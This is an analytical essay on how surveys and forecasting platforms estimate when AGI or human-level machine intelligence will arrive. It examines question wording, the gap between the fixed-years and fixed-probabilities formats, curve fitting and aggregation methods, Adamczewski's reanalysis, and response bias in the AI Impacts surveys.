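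In this example, a majority has an 80% chance (*q*) of agreeing that AGI exists when it does, and a 5% chance (*f*) when it doesn't. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2045 should then give a 42.5% chance of majority agreement by that year, so the 50% date for agreement comes later than the one for AGI itself. When AGI is unlikely, the agreement forecast is instead the higher of the two. If the forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of existing by 2030, the chance of agreement should be 8.75%, and a majority that agreed would more likely be wrong than right. Asking about agreement can therefore make the early part of a forecast too high and push the median later.

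The rule lets the Forecasting Research Institute score and reward forecasts of events that have no agreed test, but it also makes the answers easy to misdescribe, as happened with the panel's first report in November 2025. For one question, panelists forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of three scenarios, called slow, moderate and rapid, as the best match for AI progress by the end of 2030. The average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23% of panelists, but the Institute's announcement reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of that scenario.

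Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Two people who expect 30% of the panel to choose a scenario both answer 30%, even if one is 51% sure and the other is 99% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

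Two people can expect the same share of a panel to choose "rapid" even if one thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the other does. Suppose Anna thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a sixth if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is 8% + 15% = 23%. Ben thinks rapid progress is 25% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. His expected vote share is 20% + 3% = 23%.

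One of the report's authors defended presenting the answers as probabilities, saying the question relied on the panel's collective judgement, an approach that earlier research supports. But the author accepted that the report should say the scenarios were only the "best matching" ones. By 2 December 2025 the Institute had changed its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. I think Bouchard was right about this, and the correction matters because the first version was easy to quote as a forecast of very fast progress.

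The 2026 AGI question doesn't have this flaw, because it asks for the *probability* that more than half of the panel will agree. For a clear-cut event, this would be almost as good as asking about the event itself. Bouchard gives the example of an Icelandic volcano erupting. Nearly all volcanologists would agree on whether it had happened, so the probability that most of them would report an eruption would be the probability of an eruption. AGI is less clear-cut. Bouchard thought that even the slow scenario for 2030 described something close to AGI, while the report's author said that some people thought the world had already reached it. If people disagree this much about what AI can do now, a majority could recognise AGI years late, or declare it early.

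### When fixed tests decide

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions about AGI that rely on fixed tests instead of a panel's opinion. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023), cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave HLMI an even chance by 2040, then defines its own target as a single software system that meets a list of criteria. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has a more demanding list. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on another forecasting site, gives the first criterion as a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine.

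On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' list of its AGI questions put the easier target at August 2028 and the harder one at October 2032. The date for the harder target has changed little since August 2025, when it was July 2032 and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041.

These dates are much earlier than those from expert surveys, partly because the questions measure something different. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a forecasting site needs criteria that someone can check, which narrows the target and probably makes the dates earlier. A system could pass every test on the list and still be unable to do many jobs. However, both questions require someone to announce the system publicly, so a system that a company kept secret would not count, although it would under ESPAI's definition.

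### The dates side by side

The table gives each survey's 50% date, with Gruetzemacher and colleagues' answers converted from years after 2018.

| Survey | What machines must do | Year asked | Sample | 50% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2012–13 | 170 responses from four expert groups | 2040 (2040–2050 by group) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 50% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2018 | 164 people at three AI conferences | 2028 |
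| Same | 90% of paid tasks | 2018 | Same | 2043 |
| Same | 90% of paid tasks, with one system | 2018 | Same | 2050–51 |
| Same | 99% of paid tasks, with or without one system | 2018 | Same | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | 2019 | 289 machine-learning authors | 2060 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every such occupation, better than the 90th-percentile professional | 2026 | LEAP's expert panellists | 2050, if most panellists agree before 2100 |
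| Metaculus, easier question | Pass a fixed list of tests | 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | Pass a harder list of tests | 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |

The difference between two rows shows the effect of wording only when the same people answered both questions at the same time, as in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' rows. The other rows also differ in who was surveyed, in what year, and how the answers were combined. For example, Müller and Bostrom's date is a median, and the mean of the same answers is 2081 because a few people gave very distant years.

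The choice of respondents alone can move the date by decades. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI put the 99% thresholds about half as far away as people at the two other conferences did, after allowing for occupation, region and gender. They summarise a survey by Toby Walsh, who asked three groups when computers would reach HLMI. AI researchers gave a median of 2065 and robotics researchers 2061, but readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI gave 2039.

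## Asking for a year or for a probability

The HLMI date also depends on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks half its respondents to give years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format) and the other half to give probabilities for set years (the fixed-years format). In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

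### One belief, two sets of answers

The format should make no difference to someone whose beliefs are consistent. Suppose Clara thinks that the chance of HLMI still not existing halves every 20 years. Her probability that it exists within *t* years is then

P(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/20).

In the fixed-probabilities format, she would give about 3 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 66 years for 90%. In the fixed-years format, she would give about 29% for 10 years ahead, 50% for 20 and 75% for 40. All six answers lie on the same curve, and both sets include a 50% chance at 20 years, although the first set covers 3 to 66 years and the second only 10 to 40.

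Real respondents differ from Clara. The table gives their median answers on HLMI before any curve fitting. The 2016 figures come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and the 2023 figures from Adamczewski.

| Round | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
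| 2016 | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 2023 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% |

In 2016, respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. In 2023 the gap was again 20 percentage points, this time at 20 years. Answers from respondents asked for years that year put a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20, while answers from those asked for probabilities took twice as long to reach the same levels, at 10 and 40 years.

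About 850 people, assigned at random, answered in each format in 2023, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between them. The 2016 sample was much smaller, and its evidence is weaker. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a regression on each person's 50% date in that survey, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and region. The fixed-probabilities format had a coefficient of −0.34 on a logarithmic scale, which means dates about 29% closer. This result was only just significant at the usual 5% level. In the same regression, people who had studied in North America gave times to HLMI almost three times as long as those who had studied in Asia.

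Asking for probabilities at fixed years also gave later dates in 2022, according to Grace and colleagues. They point out that even the later of the two 2023 dates was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 date. So the question format cannot explain why the forecast moved earlier between the two surveys.

### Jobs and narrower tasks

The format matters more for some milestones than for others. In 2016 it had almost no effect on the 50% date for automating truck driving, which was ten years away in both groups. For surgeons, the median forecast reached 50% at 30 years among respondents asked for years, but only at 50 years among those asked for probabilities. The groups differed most about their own job as AI researchers, with one giving it a 50% chance of being automated within 50 years and the other a 10% chance over the same period.

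The 32 narrower tasks in the 2016 round allow a broader check. If the group asked for a year puts the 50% date for a task seven years away, the group asked for a probability should give it at least a 50% chance within ten years. AI Impacts published the median answers in both formats. For 13 of the 32 tasks, the probability group gave less than 50% where consistency required at least 50%. For three tasks it gave more than 50% where consistency required at most 50%, and the remaining 16 showed no clear conflict. The pattern is much stronger at the 90% level, where the probability group's answers implied later dates for 26 tasks and earlier dates for only two. Some tasks had as few as 24 respondents across both formats, so any single comparison is unreliable, but random noise would not produce such a lopsided split.

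The effect of the question format is easy to miss in a smaller check. An online commenter compared ten of these tasks at the ten-year mark and was not convinced that the effect was systematic. The commenter counted five tasks with later forecasts under fixed years, three with the same forecasts and two with earlier ones. One of the five, transcribing speech, should have been counted as earlier, so the correct count is four, three and three. But nine of the ten comparisons concerned an even chance, and forecasts differ most between the formats on when a task becomes nearly certain.

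This suggests that people asked for years give less weight to later dates, and sound more certain, than people asked for probabilities. For explaining a computer's moves in a game, the median answers of people asked for years in 2016 were 5, 10 and 15 years. People asked for probabilities gave 30% within 10 years, 60% within 20 and 90% within 50. Their 90% date is more than three times as far away as the other group's 15 years, but much of that gap comes from a wider spread of possible dates rather than a later central guess.

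The 2023 answers on retail salespeople show both differences. Adamczewski notes that the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance of automation within 20 years, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 50% sooner. The median fixed-years answer for 50 years was 90%, and more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 90% sooner.

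### Possible causes

One possible explanation is that respondents anchor on the years offered. They may take 10, 20 and 50 years as a hint about when the event could plausibly happen, and spread their probability over that range. This would make forecasts for nearby tasks later, by moving some probability towards 50 years, and forecasts for distant events earlier, by putting too much probability inside the range. The forecasts for nearby tasks fit this explanation, but those for distant events contradict it. Respondents asked for probabilities for the occupation of AI researcher gave 0%, 1% and 10%, far less than the other group's dates imply. Anchoring on the years may contribute, but something stronger must counteract it for distant events.

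Low default probabilities for near dates could cause this gap between the two groups. Asked about ten years from now, a respondent may picture a world much like today's, decide that HLMI is unlikely and write 1%. The next two answers start from that figure and may not rise far enough. The median answers on HLMI in 2016, which were 1%, 10% and 30%, fit this pattern. The answers on truck driving started at 50%, and the two groups' 50% dates agreed.

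The error could also lie with the people who fill in years. Someone who thinks an event might take 400 years may hesitate to write that and put 100 instead because it looks more reasonable. The fixed-probabilities format may encourage this by implying that the chance will reach 90% at some point. Reluctance to name distant years would explain why the gap is wide for AI researchers and narrow for truck drivers. It doesn't explain the narrower tasks as well, because their dates also differ even though most of the 90% answers were 20 years or less. Not everyone is reluctant, since at least 15% of the 2023 respondents who filled in years for FAOL put the 90% date 500 years away or more.

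Some respondents may misread the fixed-years question, treating the three blanks as shares of a total. A person who thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 60% in the twenty after that should answer 10%, 40% and 100%. If they write 10%, 30% and 60%, their forecast looks much later than it is. Grace and colleagues found signs of this confusion in 2023. They dropped answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible because the chance that an event has happened can't fall as the date gets later. They also dropped answers that added up to 100% from 67 people who had given falling probabilities on another question. Anyone who misread the question but always gave rising probabilities would have stayed in the data. Misreading can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-years question also gives later dates for most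 narrower tasks, where the median answers add up to far more than 100%.

The existing data count against anchoring as the main cause, but they don't distinguish low defaults from reluctance. Both explanations predict a gap that widens with distance, and they differ only in which group they imply is mistaken. AI Impacts could test for low defaults by asking some people only for a probability at 40 years. If they gave a much higher probability than people who had first answered for 10 and 20 years, the early answers would be lowering the later ones. To test for reluctance, it could let people choose from a list of dates that runs to a thousand years. Testing for misreading requires no new survey, because anyone with the anonymised 2023 data can check whether unusually many fixed-years answers add up to exactly 100%.

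AI Impacts also put the questions to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. On most questions, the workers gave later forecasts when asked for the probability by a fixed year than when asked for a year, so the cause is probably not specific to AI researchers.

### When the question includes examples

Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which some college graduates saw example odds when estimating the existential risk from AI. Those who saw the examples gave estimates lower by a factor of nearly a million than those who didn't, about the same as the gap between 5% and one in 20 million.

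The examples probably help people judge small probabilities. Someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may otherwise write 1%, because it is the smallest number that comes naturally when filling in a percentage. After seeing the examples, they may realise that many familiar dangers are far less likely than that.

If this happened to AI researchers too, we might expect those with more practice at thinking about AI risk to give lower probabilities of disaster. But in 2023, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines put more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them only a little. This is weak evidence against the effect, since people who are already worried may think about the subject more.

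For HLMI dates, the millionfold difference in the example-odds result is less alarming than it sounds. The gap between 5% and one in 20 million is five percentage points, whereas the two HLMI formats give answers 20 points apart for the same year. Showing example odds to the fixed-years group might turn some answers of 1% within ten years into one in 10,000, but that would change the average probability by at most a point and hardly affect the 50% date. Example odds could distort estimates of small risks more, because those answers lie entirely in the range that the examples influence.

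### Which format is more accurate?

According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, psychologists who study forecasting had already found differences between asking for a year and asking for a probability, but their work does not clearly show which produces better predictions. These psychologists tend to fix the year and ask for a probability, whereas earlier surveys on HLMI fixed the probability and asked for a year.

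If respondents default to low probabilities, the fixed-years dates are too late, and if they avoid naming distant years, the fixed-probabilities dates are too early. Both could be true, in which case the right date would lie between the two. It could also lie outside that range, because the formats may share an error that comparing them would not reveal.

In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked for a year gave a date of 2040 for HLMI, close to the combined date of 2042 from the 2024 round. Because the 2024 date is also a forecast, this agreement would show only that the group expected what other researchers came to expect a year later, not that its forecast was more accurate.

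Milestones that have already been reached or missed offer a better test, but they provide little evidence about HLMI. Researchers expected most of them to be reached within about ten years, and the two question formats give their most similar answers for such milestones, at least for the 50% date. A format that was more accurate over ten years could still be less accurate over forty, where people have to imagine a much less familiar world.

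### What the combined date hides

AI Impacts gives both formats equal weight, but it can't average the answers directly, because the fixed-probabilities group supplies years and the fixed-years group supplies probabilities. Adamczewski explains that the two can be combined only as full curves. For 2023, the combined curve reaches 50% at 24 years. At that point, the fixed-probabilities group's curve is above 50% and the fixed-years group's curve is below it by about the same amount.

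Weighting the two formats equally is a reasonable hedge. If the right 50% date were 17 years away, the combined date would be seven years too late, and if it were 34 years away, ten years too early. Using only the wrong format would give an error of 17 years. Keeping the same split in every round also prevents changes in the mix of formats from shifting the published date.

But the single date hides the fact that half of the sample put HLMI twice as far away as the other half. The confidence interval around the combined curve doesn't reveal this difference either. It comes from resampling the respondents, so it shows how much the result might vary if different people answered the same mix of questions.

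In 2023 the median fixed-years respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, the longest period on the form. The 50% date for such a person therefore depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond their answers. The two formats give fairly similar results where they can be compared directly. The median date for a 10% chance was 40 years away when respondents were asked for a year and 50 when they were asked for a probability.

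Mixing the formats also makes it harder to compare ESPAI with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom, for example, asked only for years, and their result was 2040. The closest equivalent in the 2016 ESPAI is the median answer from the fixed-probabilities group, which AI Impacts gives as 2057, rather than the published 2061. Using 2057 reduces the difference between the surveys from 21 years to 17. The other four years came from how AI Impacts asked the question and combined the answers.

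## How three answers per person become one date

The published dates depend on the curves that AI Impacts fits to each respondent's three answers before averaging. Respondents only entered numbers and, as Adamczewski points out, never saw the curves used to represent their opinions.

### Fitting a curve to each person

Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative, such as waiting times. If *t* is the number of years since the survey, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then is

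F(*t*) = 1 / (Γ(*k*) θ^*k*) × ∫₀^*t* *u*^(*k*−1) e^(−*u*/θ) d*u*.

The integral adds up the probability for every moment *u* between the survey and *t*. The scale θ, measured in years, stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape *k* sets how it rises. When *k* is 1, a milestone that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving each year. When *k* is above 1, that chance starts near zero and grows. Γ(*k*), the gamma function, is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1.

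A respondent's answers consist of three years, *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, and three probabilities, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The computer chooses *k* and θ to make

(F(*t*₁) − *p*₁)² + (F(*t*₂) − *p*₂)² + (F(*t*₃) − *p*₃)²

as small as possible. This can work very well. For the 2023 median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, a gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 17 reaches 10%, 50% and 90% after 5, 20 and 53 years.

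### Averaging the curves

With *N* respondents, and F₁ to F_*N* as their fitted curves, the aggregate forecast is

F̄(*t*) = (F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + F_*N*(*t*)) / *N*,

and the published 50% date is the year in which F̄(*t*) = 0.5. This is the same as picking a respondent at random, drawing a date from that person's curve, and asking by which year half of such draws would fall.

Suppose only two people answer. Dora's 50% date is 10 years away and Emil's is 100, and both have curves with *k* = 1. The formula then simplifies to F(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the person's own median. The average reaches 50% when

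2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/100) = 1,

which gives *t* ≈ 26 years. By then Dora's curve stands at 83.5% and Emil's at 16.5%. The mean of their two medians would have been 55 years, and the geometric mean, √(10 × 100), about 32.

The combined date is so early partly because Emil's curve gives some probability to the near future. If he had ruled out the first 70 years completely, the average would have stayed below 50% for all 70, however sure Dora was. So the combined date depends a good deal on how much near-term probability the fitted curves assign for people who gave late dates.

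Changes in the early forecast also move the combined date further. Raising Dora's median from 10 years to 11 delays the combined date by 1.7 years, while raising Emil's from 100 to 101 delays it by about a month. This is mostly because one year is a tenth of Dora's forecast and only a hundredth of Emil's. But even if both changed their medians by the same percentage, Dora's change would have about twice the effect, because her curve is rising about twice as fast as Emil's at 26 years. Raising Emil's median tenfold, to 1,000 years, would postpone the combined date only to 49 years, whereas cutting Dora's to one year would bring it forward to five.

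This protects the date from a few very distant answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100,000,000 years, and found that the exact number made no difference. An answer of 10,000 years and one of 100 million years both add almost nothing to the average probability of FAOL by 2116. If the years themselves were averaged, a few such answers would dominate the result. Adamczewski reports a mean answer of 784,000 years for a 50% chance of FAOL, compared with a median of 70. Three answers of "never" among the roughly 390 people who gave years would be enough to produce a mean of about that size.

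Müller and Bostrom, who asked only for years, used no curves and published the median answer for each probability, which was 2075 for a 90% chance of HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the ESPAI date of 2047 a "median estimate" too, but that date comes from an averaged curve, and there may be few respondents whose own 50% date is near it.

### What three answers leave open

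A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15% of fits were extremely poor. In those cases the curve tended to match two answers almost exactly and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer.

One respondent, for example, gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve reached 99.98% by then. The respondent had left a one in ten chance that it would take longer, and the fit reduced this to about one in 5,000. Squared error treats this as a small mistake, no worse than putting 60% where someone answered 50%. Adamczewski prefers to minimise the log loss,

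−Σ [*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)],

where *p* is the respondent's probability, *q* is the curve's probability for the same year, and the sum runs over the three answers. By this measure, the error at 150 years is more than 25 times as bad as the one between 50% and 60%.

The bigger difficulty is extrapolating beyond the years people were asked about. The HLMI date of 2047 falls within the range of the fixed-years questions, but the FAOL date of 2116 is 43 years past the last year offered, 2073. People in the fixed-years group gave FAOL an average chance of 25% by 2073, so the rise from there to 50% comes from the fitted curves.

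The median answers from this group were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve through the last two points reaches 50% after about 160 years. A log-normal curve, another common choice for waiting times, reaches it after about 230. Both curves are within half a percentage point of every answer, so we can't tell from the answers which is better.

The choice of curve affects the aggregate less than these dates suggest, because the average for 2116 uses the height of each curve in that year. The gamma curve is at 26% in 2116 and the log-normal is at 22%. Even if every fixed-years respondent had given these answers, switching curves would change the overall average by only about two percentage points.

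At least 15% of the fixed-years group gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years. Many different curves fit those answers perfectly, including one that rises sharply in 2100 and one that stays at zero for a million years. These respondents make up about 7.5% of the whole FAOL sample, so the average for 2116 could in principle vary by as much as 7.5 percentage points depending on which curves the software picks.

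Every gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so none can represent the view of a respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never be able to do every job.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski wrote new code for the 2023 data and tried other ways of doing each step. Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, dates the resulting report to 16 December 2024. AI Impacts published the report and, in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, recommended it and invited others to use the code.

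The table compares his preferred version with his rerun of the original method.

| Question | Curves | How combined | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The rerun reproduces the published date for HLMI but puts FAOL at 2110 instead of 2116. Adamczewski doesn't explain the difference. A small difference between the curves could account for it, because the FAOL curve is so flat there that six years correspond to at most three percentage points of probability.

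Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with "flexible" curves that pass exactly through all three answers. He developed these himself and has published the fitted curves, but he keeps the mathematics private. The aggregate barely changed when he used these curves, the log loss, or other standard families such as the Weibull. He says he doesn't fully understand why the poor fits matter so little, and suggests that most of the fits were good enough.

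Arithmetic also helps to explain this. A curve can't miss a 90% answer by more than 10 points upwards or a 10% answer by more than 10 points downwards. If 15% of the curves missed by the full 10 points in the same year and direction, the average would move by 1.5 points. The fits were also rarely poor at the 50% answers, which matter most for a 50% date.

**Mean or median.** For each year, Adamczewski takes the middle individual probability instead of the average. If the example included a third person, Farid, whose curve also has *k* = 1 and whose median is 30 years, his curve would always lie between Dora's and Emil's, so it would be the median curve. It reaches 20% after 10 years, 50% after 30 and 80% after 70. The mean of the three curves reaches the same levels after 7, 28 and 100 years.

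The real data show the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, which makes the forecast look more confident. Dora's near-certainty raises the mean in the early years and Emil's doubts lower it in the later ones, but neither affects the median unless their answer moves to the other side of Farid's.

Adamczewski likes the median because it gives the same answer whether we combine probabilities or years, though he hadn't proved that this always holds. It does hold when the number of respondents is odd and their curves rise steadily. The median curve then reaches 50% as soon as more than half of the individual curves have reached it, and that date is the median of the individual 50% dates. The same argument works for any other probability.

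He rates the numerical impact of this change as high, but his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". The median ignores how extreme the other answers are. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme answers more weight than the ordinary mean does. Answers of 1% and 10% have an ordinary mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of 3.2%. If the 1% becomes 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%.

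This method fails on the survey data because many respondents give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the whole result zero. Adamczewski tried moving the most extreme values inwards to a fixed limit. The result came close to the ordinary mean when the limit was odds of about one to ten. In effect, the published method treats a 1% answer much like a 10% answer. This is awkward because AI Impacts asks half its respondents when the chance will reach 10% and 90%.

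Adamczewski pools the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions, giving each question equal weight. He argues that people will quote a single number whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two lets them choose which. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, none gave only the FAOL date, and the other 13 gave neither. The sample is small, but the result fits how the news usually reports the survey.

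Adamczewski gives years only for the combined changes, but we can use the table to estimate roughly how much each choice moves the date. If we pool the questions and keep the mean, the curve reaches 50% when the HLMI and FAOL probabilities add up to 100%. They add up to a little over 70% in 2051 and to 130% in 2110. If we draw straight lines between the table's dates, the sum reaches 100% in 2080. Allowing for the flattening of both curves brings that to the early 2070s, so pooling accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073.

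Using the median instead of the mean changes the date more at probabilities far from 50%. The pooled mean would reach 20% in the mid-2030s, whereas the pooled median doesn't reach it until 2048. The pooled mean would reach 80% after 2110, probably long after, whereas the median reaches it in 2103.

Using the same survey, the original paper gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while Adamczewski gives automation a 20% chance by 2048. Pooling explains part of the difference, lowering the probability for 2048 from about 51% to about 35%. Taking the median explains the rest, lowering it to 20%.

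Grilo presented the new figures as evidence that experts' timelines are longer than people have been told. That is a fair point about FAOL for anyone who had heard only the HLMI date. But Adamczewski found no error that makes the HLMI date of 2047 too early. The later date comes from counting both questions equally, and people who think the FAOL respondents misunderstood their question have no reason to accept it. AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds, but the 2024 results still give separate dates for the two questions, according to Portfolio.

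### How far respondents disagree

Adamczewski would prefer to drop the single 50% date and say that the median expert thinks automation of all tasks or occupations is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. The middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

These figures still come from fitted curves and, as Adamczewski acknowledges, nobody answered a question about 2048 or 2103. In a comment on Grilo's post, Dillon Grannis took the figures to mean that at least 25% of experts believe automation is certain by 2103, and he doubted that such people were really experts. Grilo agreed that such people were overconfident.

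Some respondents probably are certain about 2103. More than a quarter of those who gave a probability for the automation of retail sales by 2073 answered 100%. But the survey didn't ask how many are certain about 2103. Half the sample answered fixed-years questions, which stopped decades earlier, and the other half gave dates only for probabilities up to 90%. Someone who gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving within 50 years hasn't claimed to be certain, yet a gamma curve through the median HLMI answers reaches about 98% by 2103.

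The raw answers differ widely even before any curves are fitted to them. The table gives the range of the middle 70% of the 2023 answers.

| Question | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance at the last year offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 7 to 50 | 4% to 75% | 10% to 95% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 20 to 200 | 0% to 30% | 0% to 60% (50 years) |

When Adamczewski plotted individual probabilities of FAOL for 2080 and 2100, he found one cluster near zero and another near 100%. An average of about 50% in this period mostly reflects the sizes of the two groups, and relatively few people think the probability is near 50%. He found no such split for HLMI in any year.

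Part of this disagreement comes from the survey's design. The two question formats produce different dates, so some people who appear to disagree might have given similar answers to the same question. Adamczewski notes that a purist could call expert opinion here unstable rather than divided. The pooled range, from 1% to 60%, also combines answers about tasks with answers about occupations.

However, the ranges in the table are very wide even though they come from people who answered the same question in the same format. Experts also disagree about much narrower events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%.

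### What the confidence interval measures

Grace and colleagues use the bootstrap to calculate the 95% confidence interval around each aggregate curve. They draw many random samples from the respondents, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and calculate the average curve for each sample.

We can estimate its width without the data. For any given year, it extends above and below the average by about

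1.96 × *s* / √*N*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual probabilities and *N* is the number of respondents. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, *s* can be at most about 0.5. With 1,714 answers on HLMI, the interval can therefore reach no more than about 2.4 percentage points either side of the average, even if half the respondents say 0% and the other half say 100%. Adamczewski calculated the range that contains 95% of the individual curves, and it covers almost the entire chart.

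More respondents would narrow the interval even if they disagreed just as much. Four times as many would halve its width. Grace and colleagues warn about this in the caption to their chart, where the 2023 interval is narrower than the 2022 interval because the sample was larger, not because opinions had converged. Adamczewski omits the interval from his own charts and shades the middle half of the individual curves instead.

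A narrow interval for the probability can also correspond to a wide interval for the date. With 774 answers on FAOL, the limit is about 3.5 percentage points. Around 2110 the FAOL curve rises by at most half a point a year, so a three-point error would move the 50% date by at least six years. It could move the date much further if the true date is later, because the curve takes until 2843 to climb from 50% to 80%.

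Grace and colleagues observe that when answers differ this much, few respondents can be close to the truth. The average may still be accurate, as averages of many rough guesses sometimes are, but only if people's mistakes cancel out. Mistakes that most respondents share would not cancel, and resampling the same people could not reveal them.

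## Who answers, and who does not

Resampling the respondents can't show what non-respondents think, and about 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not reply. The response rate has fallen in every round, from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Part of the latest fall may be due to a difference in how the rates were calculated. For 2023, Grace and colleagues excluded the 1,607 email addresses that bounced or failed, while the 2024 rate in Portfolio's account is the number of replies divided by all invitations sent. Calculated that way, the 2023 rate is 14%.

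Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. ESPAI's response rate is ordinary by that standard, but that doesn't make its sample representative.

Because the aggregate forecast is an average of probabilities, we can work out how far the missing answers could move it. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047. The average over everyone would be 7.5% if every non-respondent had said 0%, and 92.5% if they had all said 100%. So we can conclude very little about the whole group from the replies unless we assume something about how non-respondents would have answered.

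A milder example gives a better idea of the likely error. Suppose half of all researchers give HLMI a 70% chance by 2047 and the other half give it 30%, so the true average is 50%. If 20% of the first half reply and 10% of the second, the overall response rate is 15%, as in 2023, but two-thirds of the answers come from the first half. The sample average is then 57%. Around 2047 the HLMI curve rises by roughly one percentage point a year, so the published date would be six or seven years too early. That error is serious, but smaller than the 17-year gap between the two question formats.

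### Getting people to reply

AI Impacts tries to stop people's opinions from affecting whether they reply. In 2023 it took two groups, each 5% of its address list, and offered one $50 or an equivalent donation to charity and the other nothing. The first group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then made the same offer to everyone. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

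The invitation described the topic only vaguely, but it named some of the organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* of October 2025 that the linked pages don't give prominence to human extinction. However, anyone who followed the links could read the earlier HLMI forecasts before giving their own, which might keep new answers close to old ones.

In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The most skipped question, at about 10%, was how many years it would take for the occupation of AI researcher to become automatable. Only 73% finished in 2022, so drop-outs could have affected that round more.

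Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could look at up to three pages first, so some may have left because of the questions. If all of them had given HLMI no chance by 2047, including them would have lowered the average probability for that year from 50% to 42.5%, and the average would have reached 50% about eight years later. Researchers are very unlikely to be so unanimous, so the real effect is probably much smaller.

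### Who replied less often

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, guessing where the records were unclear. They compared the two groups by gender, region, citations, the year each person started a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia. The last column of the table is an estimate from these figures.

| Group | How often they replied in 2023 | Difference in HLMI dates | Effect on the published date |
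| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers from Asia | 84% of the average rate | 11 years earlier | Nearly a year too late |
| Women | About 66% of the average rate | No significant difference reported | Probably under a year |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% of the average rate | No significant difference | Unclear, probably small |
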